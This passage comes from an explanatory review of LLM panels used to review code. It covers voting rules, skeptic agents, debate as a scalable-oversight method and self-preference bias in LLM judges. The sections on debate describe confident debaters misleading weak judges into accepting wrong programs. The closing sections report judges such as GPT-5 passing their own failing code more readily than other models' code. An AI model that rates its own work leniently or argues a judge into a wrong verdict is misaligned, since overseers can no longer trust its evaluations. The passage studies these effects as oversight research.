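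Scarinci and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their panel, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Three judges from three families, all with the same prompt, averaged 91.8%, while one family with three prompts averaged 89.9%. But each family in that study was a single model, so the within-family comparison was between different prompts for the same model. Kohli's study compared two different models within a family. Together, the results suggest that adding a new model helps more than adding a new prompt, but that choosing one from a different company adds little further benefit.

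The quality of the added reviewer matters too. In Song's experiment, reviews by the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped less with Claude's than GPT-5.4's did, but they scored below a fresh review by Claude. When *Vibe Coding on Trial* tested every possible committee of six models on database queries, the best committees often included both gpt-oss models, which come from the same company, OpenAI. Committees with weaker models were more likely to rank near the bottom. A team choosing a third reviewer should prefer a strong model from a company it already uses to a weak model from a new one.

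### Choosing a voting rule

The right voting rule depends on whether accepting a faulty change or rejecting a sound one does more harm. Suppose three independent reviewers each accept 30% of faulty changes and reject 10% of sound ones. These are the panel's error rates under three voting rules.

| A change passes if | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer accepts it | 65.7% | 0.1% |
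| A majority accepts it | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three accept it | 2.7% | 27.1% |

The majority rule reduces both errors only because each reviewer is right more than half the time on both sound and faulty changes. If each reviewer accepted 75% of faulty changes, the majority would accept 84% of them. This follows from Condorcet's theorem, which also implies that majority voting increases errors when each voter is wrong more than half the time. Overall accuracy can hide this problem when most changes are sound.

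Requiring unanimity gives every reviewer a veto. *Vibe Coding on Trial* tested this rule on 492 queries that AI models had written for an online shop's database. A query counted as correct only if it returned the right results on ten versions of the database. Individual judges varied widely, and some accepted more than 60% of the incorrect queries. Committees of two or three could filter out more of the incorrect queries while still passing most of the correct ones. Committees of four or five accepted few incorrect queries, but they also rejected more correct ones. Two committees of the same size could behave very differently, and the best committee for one model's queries may not be the best for another's. The study didn't test majority voting, so we can't tell from it whether unanimity works better.

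For the same reason, a team can't copy a voting threshold from someone else's panel. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten current models check answers to hard exam questions against the official answers. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, but the share of their mistakes that were false acceptances differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. Replacing one reviewer with an equally accurate one could therefore make the panel noticeably more lenient or stricter under the same voting rule.

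### Majority vote and minority veto with lenient judges

Jain and colleagues compared voting rules for a panel in which almost every judge was too lenient. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

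Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. They then tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if a few reviewers vote "invalid". With a threshold of four votes out of 14, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

The veto was clearly better, but it still let more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback through. If 14 independent judges had each caught 25%, a majority rule would have caught about 4% and a four-vote veto about 48%. Both actual results were much closer to 25%, because when judges share errors, any voting rule performs more like a single judge. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it.

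A panel also needs a rule for missing votes. In this comparison, about 9.7% of the judgments were unusable, mostly because a judge had not repeated the feedback or its line number in the required format. The majority rule needed eight votes of "valid", so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. The veto counted only votes of "invalid", so missing votes had little effect on it.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so it suits these 14 lenient judges and is not a general recommendation. Shu's judges were too strict. If any four judges on a much stricter panel could block a change, the panel would reject a lot of sound code.

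### Correcting the total instead of the votes

To compare models, a team needs the right total for each model, but not the right verdict on every item. Jain and colleagues estimate that total by modelling the judges' errors, using an equation equivalent to the pass-rate formula in the first section.

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. If a model's true precision (the share of its feedback that is valid) is 92.5%, the judge accepts 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75, or about 94%, of its feedback. If the true precision is 70%, the judge accepts 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.75, or about 90%. Using the judge's acceptance rate to estimate precision therefore shrinks a difference of 22.5 points to less than 5.

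If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can recover the true precision by subtracting 0.75 from the reported share and dividing by 0.21. But dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake. If the judge really caught 30% of invalid feedback instead of 25%, a reported share of 89.7% would correspond to a true precision of about 76%, not 70%.

Jain and colleagues therefore estimated all the rates together. They used regression to find the 14 precisions and 28 judge error rates that best explain the 196 reported shares (14 judges for each of 14 models). The shares alone are not enough, because mediocre feedback with a lenient judge can produce the same figure as good feedback with an accurate judge. Human labels for some of the models help separate the two cases.

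| Method | Largest error in a model's estimated precision |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points (4.8 after repairing missing votes) |
| Four-vote veto, after repairs | 2.8 points |
| Regression without labels | 15.8 points |
| Regression with labels for five models | 1.2 points |

With labels for just one model, the regression roughly matched the veto. However, Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling the feedback from five models took 200 hours of human work. The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient to every model, and Fiedler's experiment on exam answers, described earlier, found judges that were not. The regression study had only six labelled models, so it could test that assumption only to a limited extent.

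A company can't use this correction in place of a vote when deciding whether to merge a change. The regression might show that 30% of a model's findings are wrong, but it can't identify which ones.

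## What do skeptics add, and what do they get wrong?

A reviewer assigned to find defects tends to report some whether or not they exist. Its instructions usually imply that something is wrong, and an empty report can look like a failure to do the job. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, an engineer's account of a panel that has reviewed more than 500 pull requests, gives an unusually explicit example. All of the panel's reviewers are told to assume the code contains errors, flag problems aggressively and not soften their findings.

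Those instructions are reasonable only because a second agent, the skeptic, then tries to defend the code against each finding. The skeptic can remove a false finding but can't recover a defect that nobody reported, so the first reviewer should err toward reporting too much. A reviewer working alone has to use the same level of caution for finding defects and for rejecting false findings.

Many of the false findings in that account came from missing information. One reviewer warned that a database query lacked the usual security setting, but the service worked without that setting by design. Another called a component unused because the code that used it was outside the diff. A third objected to a fixed page height that deliberately matched an existing page. Telling these reviewers to be more careful would probably not have helped much, because each finding was sensible given the code the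 reviewer had seen. The second agent refuted these findings by looking at more of the project.

The account reports a false positive rate of about 7%, compared with 30–60% for single reviewers on the same project. In a detailed sample of nine pull requests, the second agents confirmed 101 findings, rejected 8 and left 3 for people to decide. The 7% is therefore the share of findings that the second agents rejected, and it doesn't measure how many false findings reached programmers. An agent that confirmed every finding would have scored 0%. People check about a tenth of the rejections each week, which can reveal real defects that the agents wrongly dismissed, but not false findings that they confirmed.

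### What a skeptic does to a list of findings

In a hypothetical example, reviewers report 100 findings, of which 40 are true. A skeptic removes 80% of the false findings and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 36 true findings and 12 false ones, so precision rises from 40% to 75%, but four real defects go unreported.

The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of true findings for each false one:

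odds after = odds before × (share of true findings kept ÷ share of false findings kept)

Here the skeptic keeps 90% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones, which multiplies the odds that a remaining finding is true by 4.5, from 40:60 to 3:1. A second skeptic with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 4.5 again if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

But the second skeptic reviews only the findings that the first one accepted, including 12 false ones. If both skeptics tend to make the same mistakes, the second will accept most of those 12 too. Suppose it removes only two of them, along with one more true finding.

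| | True findings left | False findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skeptic | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| One skeptic | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Two skeptics, independent errors | 32.4 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Two skeptics, shared blind spots | 35 | 10 | 78% |

The second skeptic adds 18 points of precision if its errors are independent of the first's, but only 3 if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are also why a panel of nine judges may be worth only about two votes. Even independent skeptics would together reject nearly a fifth of the real defects.

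Whether one skeptic is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed defect does. In the first section's invented example, checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. The original 100 findings would take programmers 2,200 minutes, and the 48 that survive the skeptic would take 720. The skeptic saves 1,480 minutes but loses four defects, so it is worthwhile only if an average missed defect does less harm than losing 370 minutes of work, or about six hours. That may be true of a clumsy function name, but not of a leak of customers' bills. A team could let the skeptic delete minor findings and have a person review any blocker it disputes.

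### How many real defects do skeptics reject?

Published results usually include more information about the false findings that skeptics remove than about the true ones they remove. Anthropic reports that, of the findings that pass its panel's filter, its engineers mark fewer than 1% as incorrect. This suggests that the findings are good, although an engineer may ignore a bad one without marking it. The figure doesn't show how many real defects the filter removed.

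*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tested a tool that looks for flaws in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, both with and without its skeptic. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the skeptic raised precision from 14% to 51%. But the tool detected more real flaws without the skeptic, whichever model it used. The paper suggests that the missed flaws were probably minor. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026), a checking stage raised a security-testing agent's median precision from 35% to 47% without a statistically significant change in recall.

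Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, counted the losses directly. They took 200 warnings about Android device drivers from conventional analysis programs, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 false alarms. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each warning with access to the full source code and could dismiss it, keep it or abstain. They also tested BugLens, an earlier system in which a language model makes the decision, and a new system called Evident. All the results below use GPT-5.5, and the last column is calculated from the counts.

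| | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) | Real bugs among remaining warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 44% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| Evident | 102 | 0 | 41% |

Codex removed 78% of the false alarms, about the same share as the skeptic in the invented example, but it removed 45% of the real bugs instead of 10%. When told to be cautious, it kept seven more real bugs and only one more false alarm. Any team that uses a skeptic should probably copy that instruction, though the cautious version still removed 11 of the 40 real bugs, which is a lot.

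Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that refuting a reported bug is logically harder than confirming it. A reviewer can confirm the bug with one run of the program in which the error happens, but has to rule out every such run to refute it. A model can easily write a convincing refutation that covers the likely cases and misses an unusual one.

A model and a human reviewer both wrongly dismissed one of the study's warnings. It looked like a false alarm because the code checked that a number was small enough before using it to write to a list. But the check allowed large negative numbers, and a later conversion to a smaller number format could turn one of these into a positive number that was too big. The dismissal would have been correct if the number had been the type the nearby code suggested.

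Evident leaves the decision to a conventional analysis tool. The language model writes a small program that recreates the surroundings of the suspicious code, and the tool works out whether the error can occur there for any permitted input. Evident dismisses a warning only if the tool rules the error out. The tool could still miss a bug if the model recreates the surroundings incorrectly, for example by assuming that users never enter negative numbers. Evident therefore makes the model leave such inputs unrestricted and runs several checks on the program it writes.

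These restrictions mattered. When the model could choose the range of inputs and nobody checked its program, the system lost nine real bugs. When GPT-5.5 saw the analysis results and made the final decision itself, it lost four and removed four fewer false alarms than the tool had. In three of those four cases, it reasoned incorrectly about how the programming language handles whole numbers.

Evident lost no real bugs with any of the four models tested, but the test included only 40 real bugs, so a loss rate of several percent could easily have produced the same result. The researchers also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, although with a different model. The method needs a precisely defined error, such as writing past the end of a list, so no such tool can decide whether a function is needlessly complicated.

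*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to protect real findings, which works for ordinary review comments. The skeptic sees only the diff, although the original reviewer could search the whole project. The skeptic may delete a comment only if the diff directly contradicts it. It must keep any comment that depends on code elsewhere, because the reviewer may have seen evidence that the skeptic hasn't. The skeptic can't add comments, and if its answer is unreadable, all the comments stay.

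In the billing example, this rule would have kept the true finding that the website still shows old bills after a correction. The skeptics rejected it because "issued bills never change", but nothing in the diff shows that. The rule would also have kept the false finding about blank months, because the check that prevents them is in another file. If the skeptics had rejected only the finding about the order of the inputs, precision would have been 60% instead of 67%, and recall 75% instead of 50%.

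On 200 real pull requests, OpenCodeReview had 25–38% precision and 12–20% recall across six models. Claude Code's built-in review command, tested with five of those models, had 7–16% precision and 13–29% recall. Li, Zhuang and colleagues credit the skeptic with much of the difference in precision. But OpenCodeReview also chooses files differently and gives its reviewers different tools, and the study didn't test a version without the skeptic.

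### How Refute-or-Promote works

The most elaborate use of skeptics so far is *Refute-or-Promote*. The engineer Abhinav Agarwal developed this method during a 31-day search for defects in seven projects, including encryption libraries, compilers and the official C++ standard. Agarwal was looking for old defects in published software, not reviewing new changes, but the same steps could apply to a panel's findings.

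At least three agents first look for possible defects. Each searches a different part of the project with different background material, such as past security flaws or a list of recently edited files, and has to explain why each defect it reports might not be real. The reported defects then go through four stages.

| Stage | Who examines the candidate | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| A | One advocate and two skeptics | The skeptics get the claim but not the advocate's argument |
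| B | Two advocates and three skeptics | One advocate and one skeptic get a full summary; another advocate and another skeptic start afresh; a stronger model, acting as the third skeptic, gets a partial summary |
| C | Agents that run the software | The software itself, to test whether the defect occurs and how serious it is |
| D | A critic from another model family | A short summary and the places in the code to start from |

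Advocates argue that a candidate defect is real while skeptics, working at the same time, try to show that it isn't. The candidate passes stage A only if no skeptic can refute it with evidence from the code and the advocate makes a plausible case for it. The advocates help keep real defects from being rejected because they look doubtful at first. The skeptics don't see the advocates' arguments, which makes them less likely to anchor on those arguments.

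Stage C is the required practical test. A candidate with strong arguments but no test result may go on to stage D with a warning attached. However, no security finding should reach a project's maintainers without confirmation. The C++ standard is a document and can't be run, so Agarwal relied on differences between compilers and on the standards committee's decisions. Skeptics also challenge severity claims in stage C, and they lowered the score in eight of the nine cases Agarwal measured.

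The critic in stage D is meant to catch mistakes that models from one family share. It rejected about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages. On one project, a critic from another family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that the first family had approved. A coordinating agent moves candidates between stages. A person reviews the final findings and can overrule a rejection.

### What the counts show

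The searches produced about 171 candidate security defects, and the method rejected about 135 (79%). Agarwal changed the procedure during the work and calculated this total afterwards. In two later searches that used the settled version, the method rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

The paper also reports that stage A rejected about 63% of all candidates and stage B about 42% of the rest. At those rates, about 63 of the 171 candidates would remain after stage A and 37 after stage B. About 36 survived the whole process, so stages C and D together could have rejected only one. But the critic in stage D alone rejected about five, so the stage rates are approximate. Agarwal, working alone, assigned the rejections to stages afterward, and some projects had several rounds of candidates that don't fit neatly into one sequence.

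A high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections were right. A method that discarded 79% of candidates at random would have the same rejection rate but no effect on precision. Better evidence comes from outsiders who accepted the results. Four of the defects received official vulnerability numbers, maintainers merged eight more security-related fixes, and the C++ committee accepted a correction to its standard. The model subscription cost about $250, not counting Agarwal's own work.

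It is hard to say how much of this success came from the skeptics. Agarwal has expertise in the field, chose the targets and worked alone, and nobody has independently repeated the work. Two of the four numbered vulnerabilities came from an early search, before the method had its final form. Two other searches, one of them in the code that runs JavaScript in Chrome, produced no findings that survived. The work also didn't include an ablation, an experiment that removes one part at a time to see what each contributes. The advocates, the withheld arguments, the outside critic and the test may all have helped, or the test may account for nearly all of the success.

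Agarwal also did not measure recall, which would require checking the 135 rejected candidates or running the method on software with known defects. At least one of the rejected candidates was a real defect.

### When every reviewer agrees and is wrong

The worst false finding was a nonexistent defect in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 agents took part in the search, and ten reviewers, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, unanimously agreed that an attacker could learn about secret messages by watching how OpenSSL responded to altered ones.

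The reviewers had assumed that a decrypted message in the expected format meant the program had recovered the right key. That is true of a genuine message, but an altered message can have the right format by chance. It then produces a wrong key, which fails a later check in the same way as any other wrong key. An agent that had not seen the discussion compiled the library and ran three cases. The two with wrong keys gave identical results, so the attacker would have learned nothing.

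More reviewers of the same kind would probably not have helped. All ten relied on the same mistaken step, which looked correct to anyone who thought only about genuine messages. The test worked because it didn't depend on that step. If the claim had been true, two cases would have given different results, and they didn't. This failure led Agarwal to make the test compulsory, so it is a failure of review by reading alone, not of the finished method.

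The opposite error occurred with lcms2, a library for handling colours in images. The skeptics unanimously rejected a real defect because they thought only a 174-megabyte file could trigger it and saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver one. Another agent, assigned to look for a smaller file, found one of less than 5 kilobytes, and Agarwal then overruled the skeptics. The defect later received an official vulnerability number.

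The skeptics treated the smallest file they had thought of as the smallest one possible. To rule out the defect, they would have had to rule out every smaller file, which is the difficulty Li, Zhou and colleagues describe. A practical test might not have saved the finding either, because a tester who used the wrong file could have concluded that the defect was harmless. The finding survived because one agent had instructions to support it and a person could reverse the decision.

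A fresh reviewer can sometimes correct a shared mistake without running anything. On wolfSSL, another encryption library, three agents read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A stronger model that had not seen their interpretation noticed the error. Tests can also mislead, as when one wolfSSL test seemed to confirm a leak but had detected a value that the test itself had calculated.

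Agreement among reviewers is some evidence that they are right, though it is weak when they come from one model family and have read the same text. Agarwal goes too far in concluding that agreement among agents should not raise confidence by itself. Agarwal's examples are memorable failures rather than a random sample of unanimous decisions, so they don't show how often unanimous reviewers are right. Kohli's nine judges were right much more often when they agreed than when they were divided.

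To correct wrong rejections, Agarwal suggests sending every unanimously rejected finding to a fresh agent told to confirm it. Nobody has tested this. It would give some true findings a second chance but also bring back some false ones, so it makes most sense when the findings then go through a practical test.

### Does it help to let the models argue?

The advocates and skeptics in Refute-or-Promote work in parallel. They could instead answer each other before a judge decides, which AI safety researchers call debate. These researchers hope debate will let a weaker model supervise a stronger one, because refuting a lie may be easier than constructing one. Two 2026 studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a model defends its own answer unopposed. The first found that debate usually made judges worse, while the second found that it often made them better.

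The first, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026), tested debates on Python exercises and ARC-AGI visual puzzles. GPT-5-mini argued with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B argued with Qwen3-4B as judge. In half the comparisons, two models each wrote and defended an answer. In the other half, one model wrote an answer and a critic responded to it. The models could take whichever side they believed, and when there were two answers, the judge could call both right or both wrong.

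Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. The largest harm came on the Python exercises when two copies of GPT-5-mini each defended a program. The judge accepted 30% of the wrong programs when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both programs were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate.

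Compared with showing the judge no arguments, debate changed 21% of the verdicts, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Consultancy changed fewer than 5%. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident models answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. When both programs are wrong, neither debater has much reason to say so.

The 90% figure may exaggerate the problem. In a later paper, the same researchers and a third author attribute it to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the exercises. One exercise required a series of dates that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but its test accepted only nine. A program that returned ten would fail, and if a judge accepted it after a good explanation, that would be counted as a false acceptance. An automated review with several models found at least one problem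 in 57% of the original exercises.

This is a plausible partial explanation, but the first study's explanation was that the judges were too easily convinced. Some of the exercises had already been repaired for the first study, and the later paper doesn't repeat the comparison on the fully repaired set, so it isn't clear how much of the 90% came from bad tests.

### When a critic helps the judge

That later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), is the second study. It used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2. Each time, one copy of a model wrote a single answer, another copy acted as the only critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

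The study scores the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for identifying incorrect ones. A judge that accepts everything gets zero on the second, even if most answers are correct. The table shows how much debate raised this score compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in samples of correct verdicts.

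| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
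| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the other two results are not. In the successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false rejection rate about the same.

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to work. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the criticism instead of accepting and summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and both failed in the other two, so the study can't show which one matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to rule out other explanations.

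*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a second article on the experiments, includes an example of each outcome. In one contest problem, the program had to build a tree, a branching structure, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. The program rejected totals that were too small, but it used the wrong minimum. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points has a minimum total of 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, and that the program's check would not catch this. The judge worked through the argument itself and rejected the program.

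In the other example, a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero, and the critic correctly flagged the error. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, produced a table that looked like a careful check, but the row for zero relied on a special case that didn't exist in the code. The judge therefore confidently dismissed the objection and accepted the program as correct. Running the program once with an input of zero would have shown the error.

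This example also helps reconcile the two studies. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both and did not benefit from debate in either. The first study's other judge, GPT-5-nano, is also a small model. If weak judges tend to weigh arguments instead of checking them, more argument gives them more chances to be misled.

### One critique or a full debate?

A full debate gave the judges no measurable advantage over a single critique. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they saw the whole exchange or only the critic's first statement. The next table shows the macro-F1 scores when Qwen3.5-122B wrote and criticised the code. The study first used the smaller judge, then gave the same material to a judge as large as the critic.

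| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The answer and its author's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| A full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

One critique raised the smaller judge's score by 18.5 points but the larger judge's by only 4.6, because the larger judge could already find most of the errors without help. Upgrading the judge and adding a critic are therefore partly substitutes. In a preliminary test, a second defence did not help the judges as a critic did. Hearing two authors each defend their own program made no significant difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge and made the smaller Qwen3-4B judge worse.

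Part of debate's original advantage came from a bad prompt. The judges were instructed to distrust the author's defence and to work through an example before deciding. When the researchers removed these and other instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The instructions had led the judge to invent counterexamples, sometimes with arithmetic errors, and reject correct programs. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse, partly because it failed more often to give its verdict in the required format.

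With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, a full debate beat consultancy by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. One critique still beat the answer alone by 5.7 points. These results suggest that a panel with a strong judge can expect some benefit from one critique but has little reason to run a longer exchange.

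## Do models favour their own code?

The best available judge of a group of coding models is often one of them. If that model passes more of its own code than of the others', it may have written better code. It may also be lenient to every model, or show self-preference, which means rating its own code higher than the code deserves.

Verdicts alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Suppose a judge reviews 100 of its own patches and 100 from another model, and never rejects a correct one.

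| | Own patches that are sound | Own patches passed | Other model's patches that are sound | Other model's patches passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own code is better | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| It is lenient to everyone | 80 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| It favours itself | 60 | 80 | 60 | 64 |

In every row, the judge passes more of its own patches than of the other model's. But the lenient judge accepts half of the faulty patches from each model, while the self-preferring judge accepts half of its own faulty patches (20 of 40) and only a tenth of the other model's (4 of 40). To tell leniency from self-preference, a researcher needs ground truth about which patches are faulty, and code from other models for comparison.

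*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies did not separate self-preference from real differences in quality. In those studies, a strong model that correctly preferred its own work to a much weaker model's every time would have looked completely biased.

Essays and chat answers can't be checked by running tests, so researchers use substitutes for ground truth. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge with the combined verdict of three other strong models. Those three models preferred Qwen2.5-72B's answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 54.5% of the time. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, so it had, if anything, underrated them. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50% of the time, would have suggested that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

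*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored as about equal. Of 20 models, eight chose their own answers too often, nine too rarely, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most extreme of the nine, consistently chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, compared with 42% for a preselected answer when both came from other models. Only 3% of the tasks involved writing code, and Claude's results on code, described below, suggest the opposite bias.

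### How GPT-5 can be 97% accurate and still favour itself

Tests provide a better standard for code. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 177 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Each model then judged all the solutions, including its own. The rubric consisted of 5,685 tests, and the judge had to decide whether the code would pass each one. Running the tests showed which decisions were correct.

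The study measures self-preference by looking only at tests that the code fails:

ratio = share of its own failed tests that the judge marks as passed ÷ share of unrelated models' failed tests that it marks as passed

Unrelated models are those from other families. A ratio of 1 means the judge treats its own failures like anyone else's.

A judge that favours its own code by a high ratio can distort a ranking less than one with a low ratio. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of its own failures and 2% of other models', a ratio of 5. If its code fails 100 of 1,000 tests, it wrongly passes 10 of those failures, compared with 2 under equal treatment. This raises its score by 0.8 points, from 90.2% to 91%. Another judge accepts 60% of its own failures and 50% of other models', a ratio of only 1.2. If its code also fails 100 tests, it wrongly passes 60 instead of 50, which raises its score by a full point,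 from 95% to 96%.

The table shows the results for eight of the judges. The last column is calculated from the published counts, as in the example, assuming that each judge wrongly rejects its own code as often as it does other models' code.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Own failures accepted | Others' failures accepted | Ratio | Points added to its own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −0.2 |
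| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |

GPT-5's ratio is very large mainly because it accepts so few of other models' failures. Its own code failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly accepted 128 of those failures. GPT-5 gave roughly 68,000 verdicts, so these 128 mistakes barely affect its overall accuracy.

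In a ranking, the points a model adds to its own score would matter more than its ratio. GPT-5 added about two points, much the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratio was 1.78. Llama 4 Maverick added over seven despite its lower ratio of 1.34, because its code failed far more tests and it accepted most of those failures.

### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to spot?

GPT-5's failures may be subtle enough to fool any judge, while a weaker model's are often obvious. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the solutions by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. If difficulty alone explained the ratio, it would fall to about 1 within each group.

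GPT-5's ratio stayed high in most groups. It was about 14 for solutions that judges assessed correctly 50–70% of the time, and about 7 for those they assessed correctly 70–80% of the time. But gpt-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 among solutions that judges assessed correctly 50–60% of the time, so some of its apparent self-preference probably reflects failures that were hard to spot.

GPT-5's bias also looks smaller when it is measured against individual rivals. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, its ratio was 6.2, which means it accepted about 6% of Claude's failures, three times its average for unrelated models. On 209 tests that both models' code failed, the ratio was 5.5 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8). This is a fairer estimate than 20, but one program may crash at once while another fails the same test only on an unusual input, so subtle mistakes could still account for part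 of the gap.

The same comparison gives little sign that GPT-5 favoured its family. It accepted about 7% of the failures of gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's other model in the study, close to the 6% for Claude. The paper reports a much higher family ratio for GPT-5, 11.9, which is meant to exclude GPT-5's own code. But the ratio probably includes that code, because 11.9 is exactly the average of GPT-5's ratios for itself and for gpt-oss-120B. The family ratios for the other judges may have the same problem.

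### Older judges of Java and Python code

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* found much weaker self-preference in 2025. Eight models, including GPT-4-turbo, wrote functions for 184 Java and 190 Python problems. They then judged each other's functions, their own, and the human-written solutions. The study compared each judge's verdicts with the test results using a bias coefficient:

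bias coefficient = (functions the judge accepts − functions that pass the tests) ÷ functions judged

If a judge accepts 70 of 100 functions and only 50 pass, the coefficient is +0.20. The coefficient is positive when the judge overrates the code and negative when it underrates it.

On Java, GPT-4-turbo's coefficient was +0.41 for its own code and between +0.19 and +0.35 for other models' code. It was the only judge with a statistically significant preference for its own code over other models', and the study rated the effect as negligible. Three of the five most reliable judges had a lower coefficient for their own code than for any other model's. The Python results were similar.

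These results are weaker evidence against self-preference than they seem, because the coefficient also depends on how good the code is. GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. If it applied those rates equally to every model's code, a model whose functions were correct 20% of the time would get a coefficient of +0.34, and one whose functions were correct 60% of the time would get +0.03. If GPT-4-turbo wrote more correct code than the other models, which seems likely, the coefficient understates how much it favoured its own code. Errors can also cancel out, so a judge that gets every verdict wrong on five correct and five faulty functions scores zero. The ratio avoids both problems by counting only faulty functions, but it ignores false rejections.

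Similar caution applies to the study's finding that every judge overrated models' code and underrated people's. The researchers had removed every problem whose human solution failed its tests, so all the remaining human code was correct, and judges could underrate it but not overrate it. GPT-4-turbo's coefficient of −0.47 for human-written Java means it rejected 47% of these correct functions. It rejected only 28% of correct functions overall, so it was stricter with people's code than with correct code from models. But the human solutions covered every problem, while the models had presumably solved mostly the easier ones. GPT-4-turbo may have been reacting to difficulty rather than authorship.

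In both studies, the better judges tended to favour their own code more. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge in the 2025 study and the only one to favour itself, and the four most accurate judges in the 2026 study had four of the five highest ratios. A likely reason is that a weak judge misses faults in all the code it reviews, so it has little room to favour its own, while a strong judge catches most faults in other models' code but may still miss the kind it makes itself.

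### Do judges recognise their own code?

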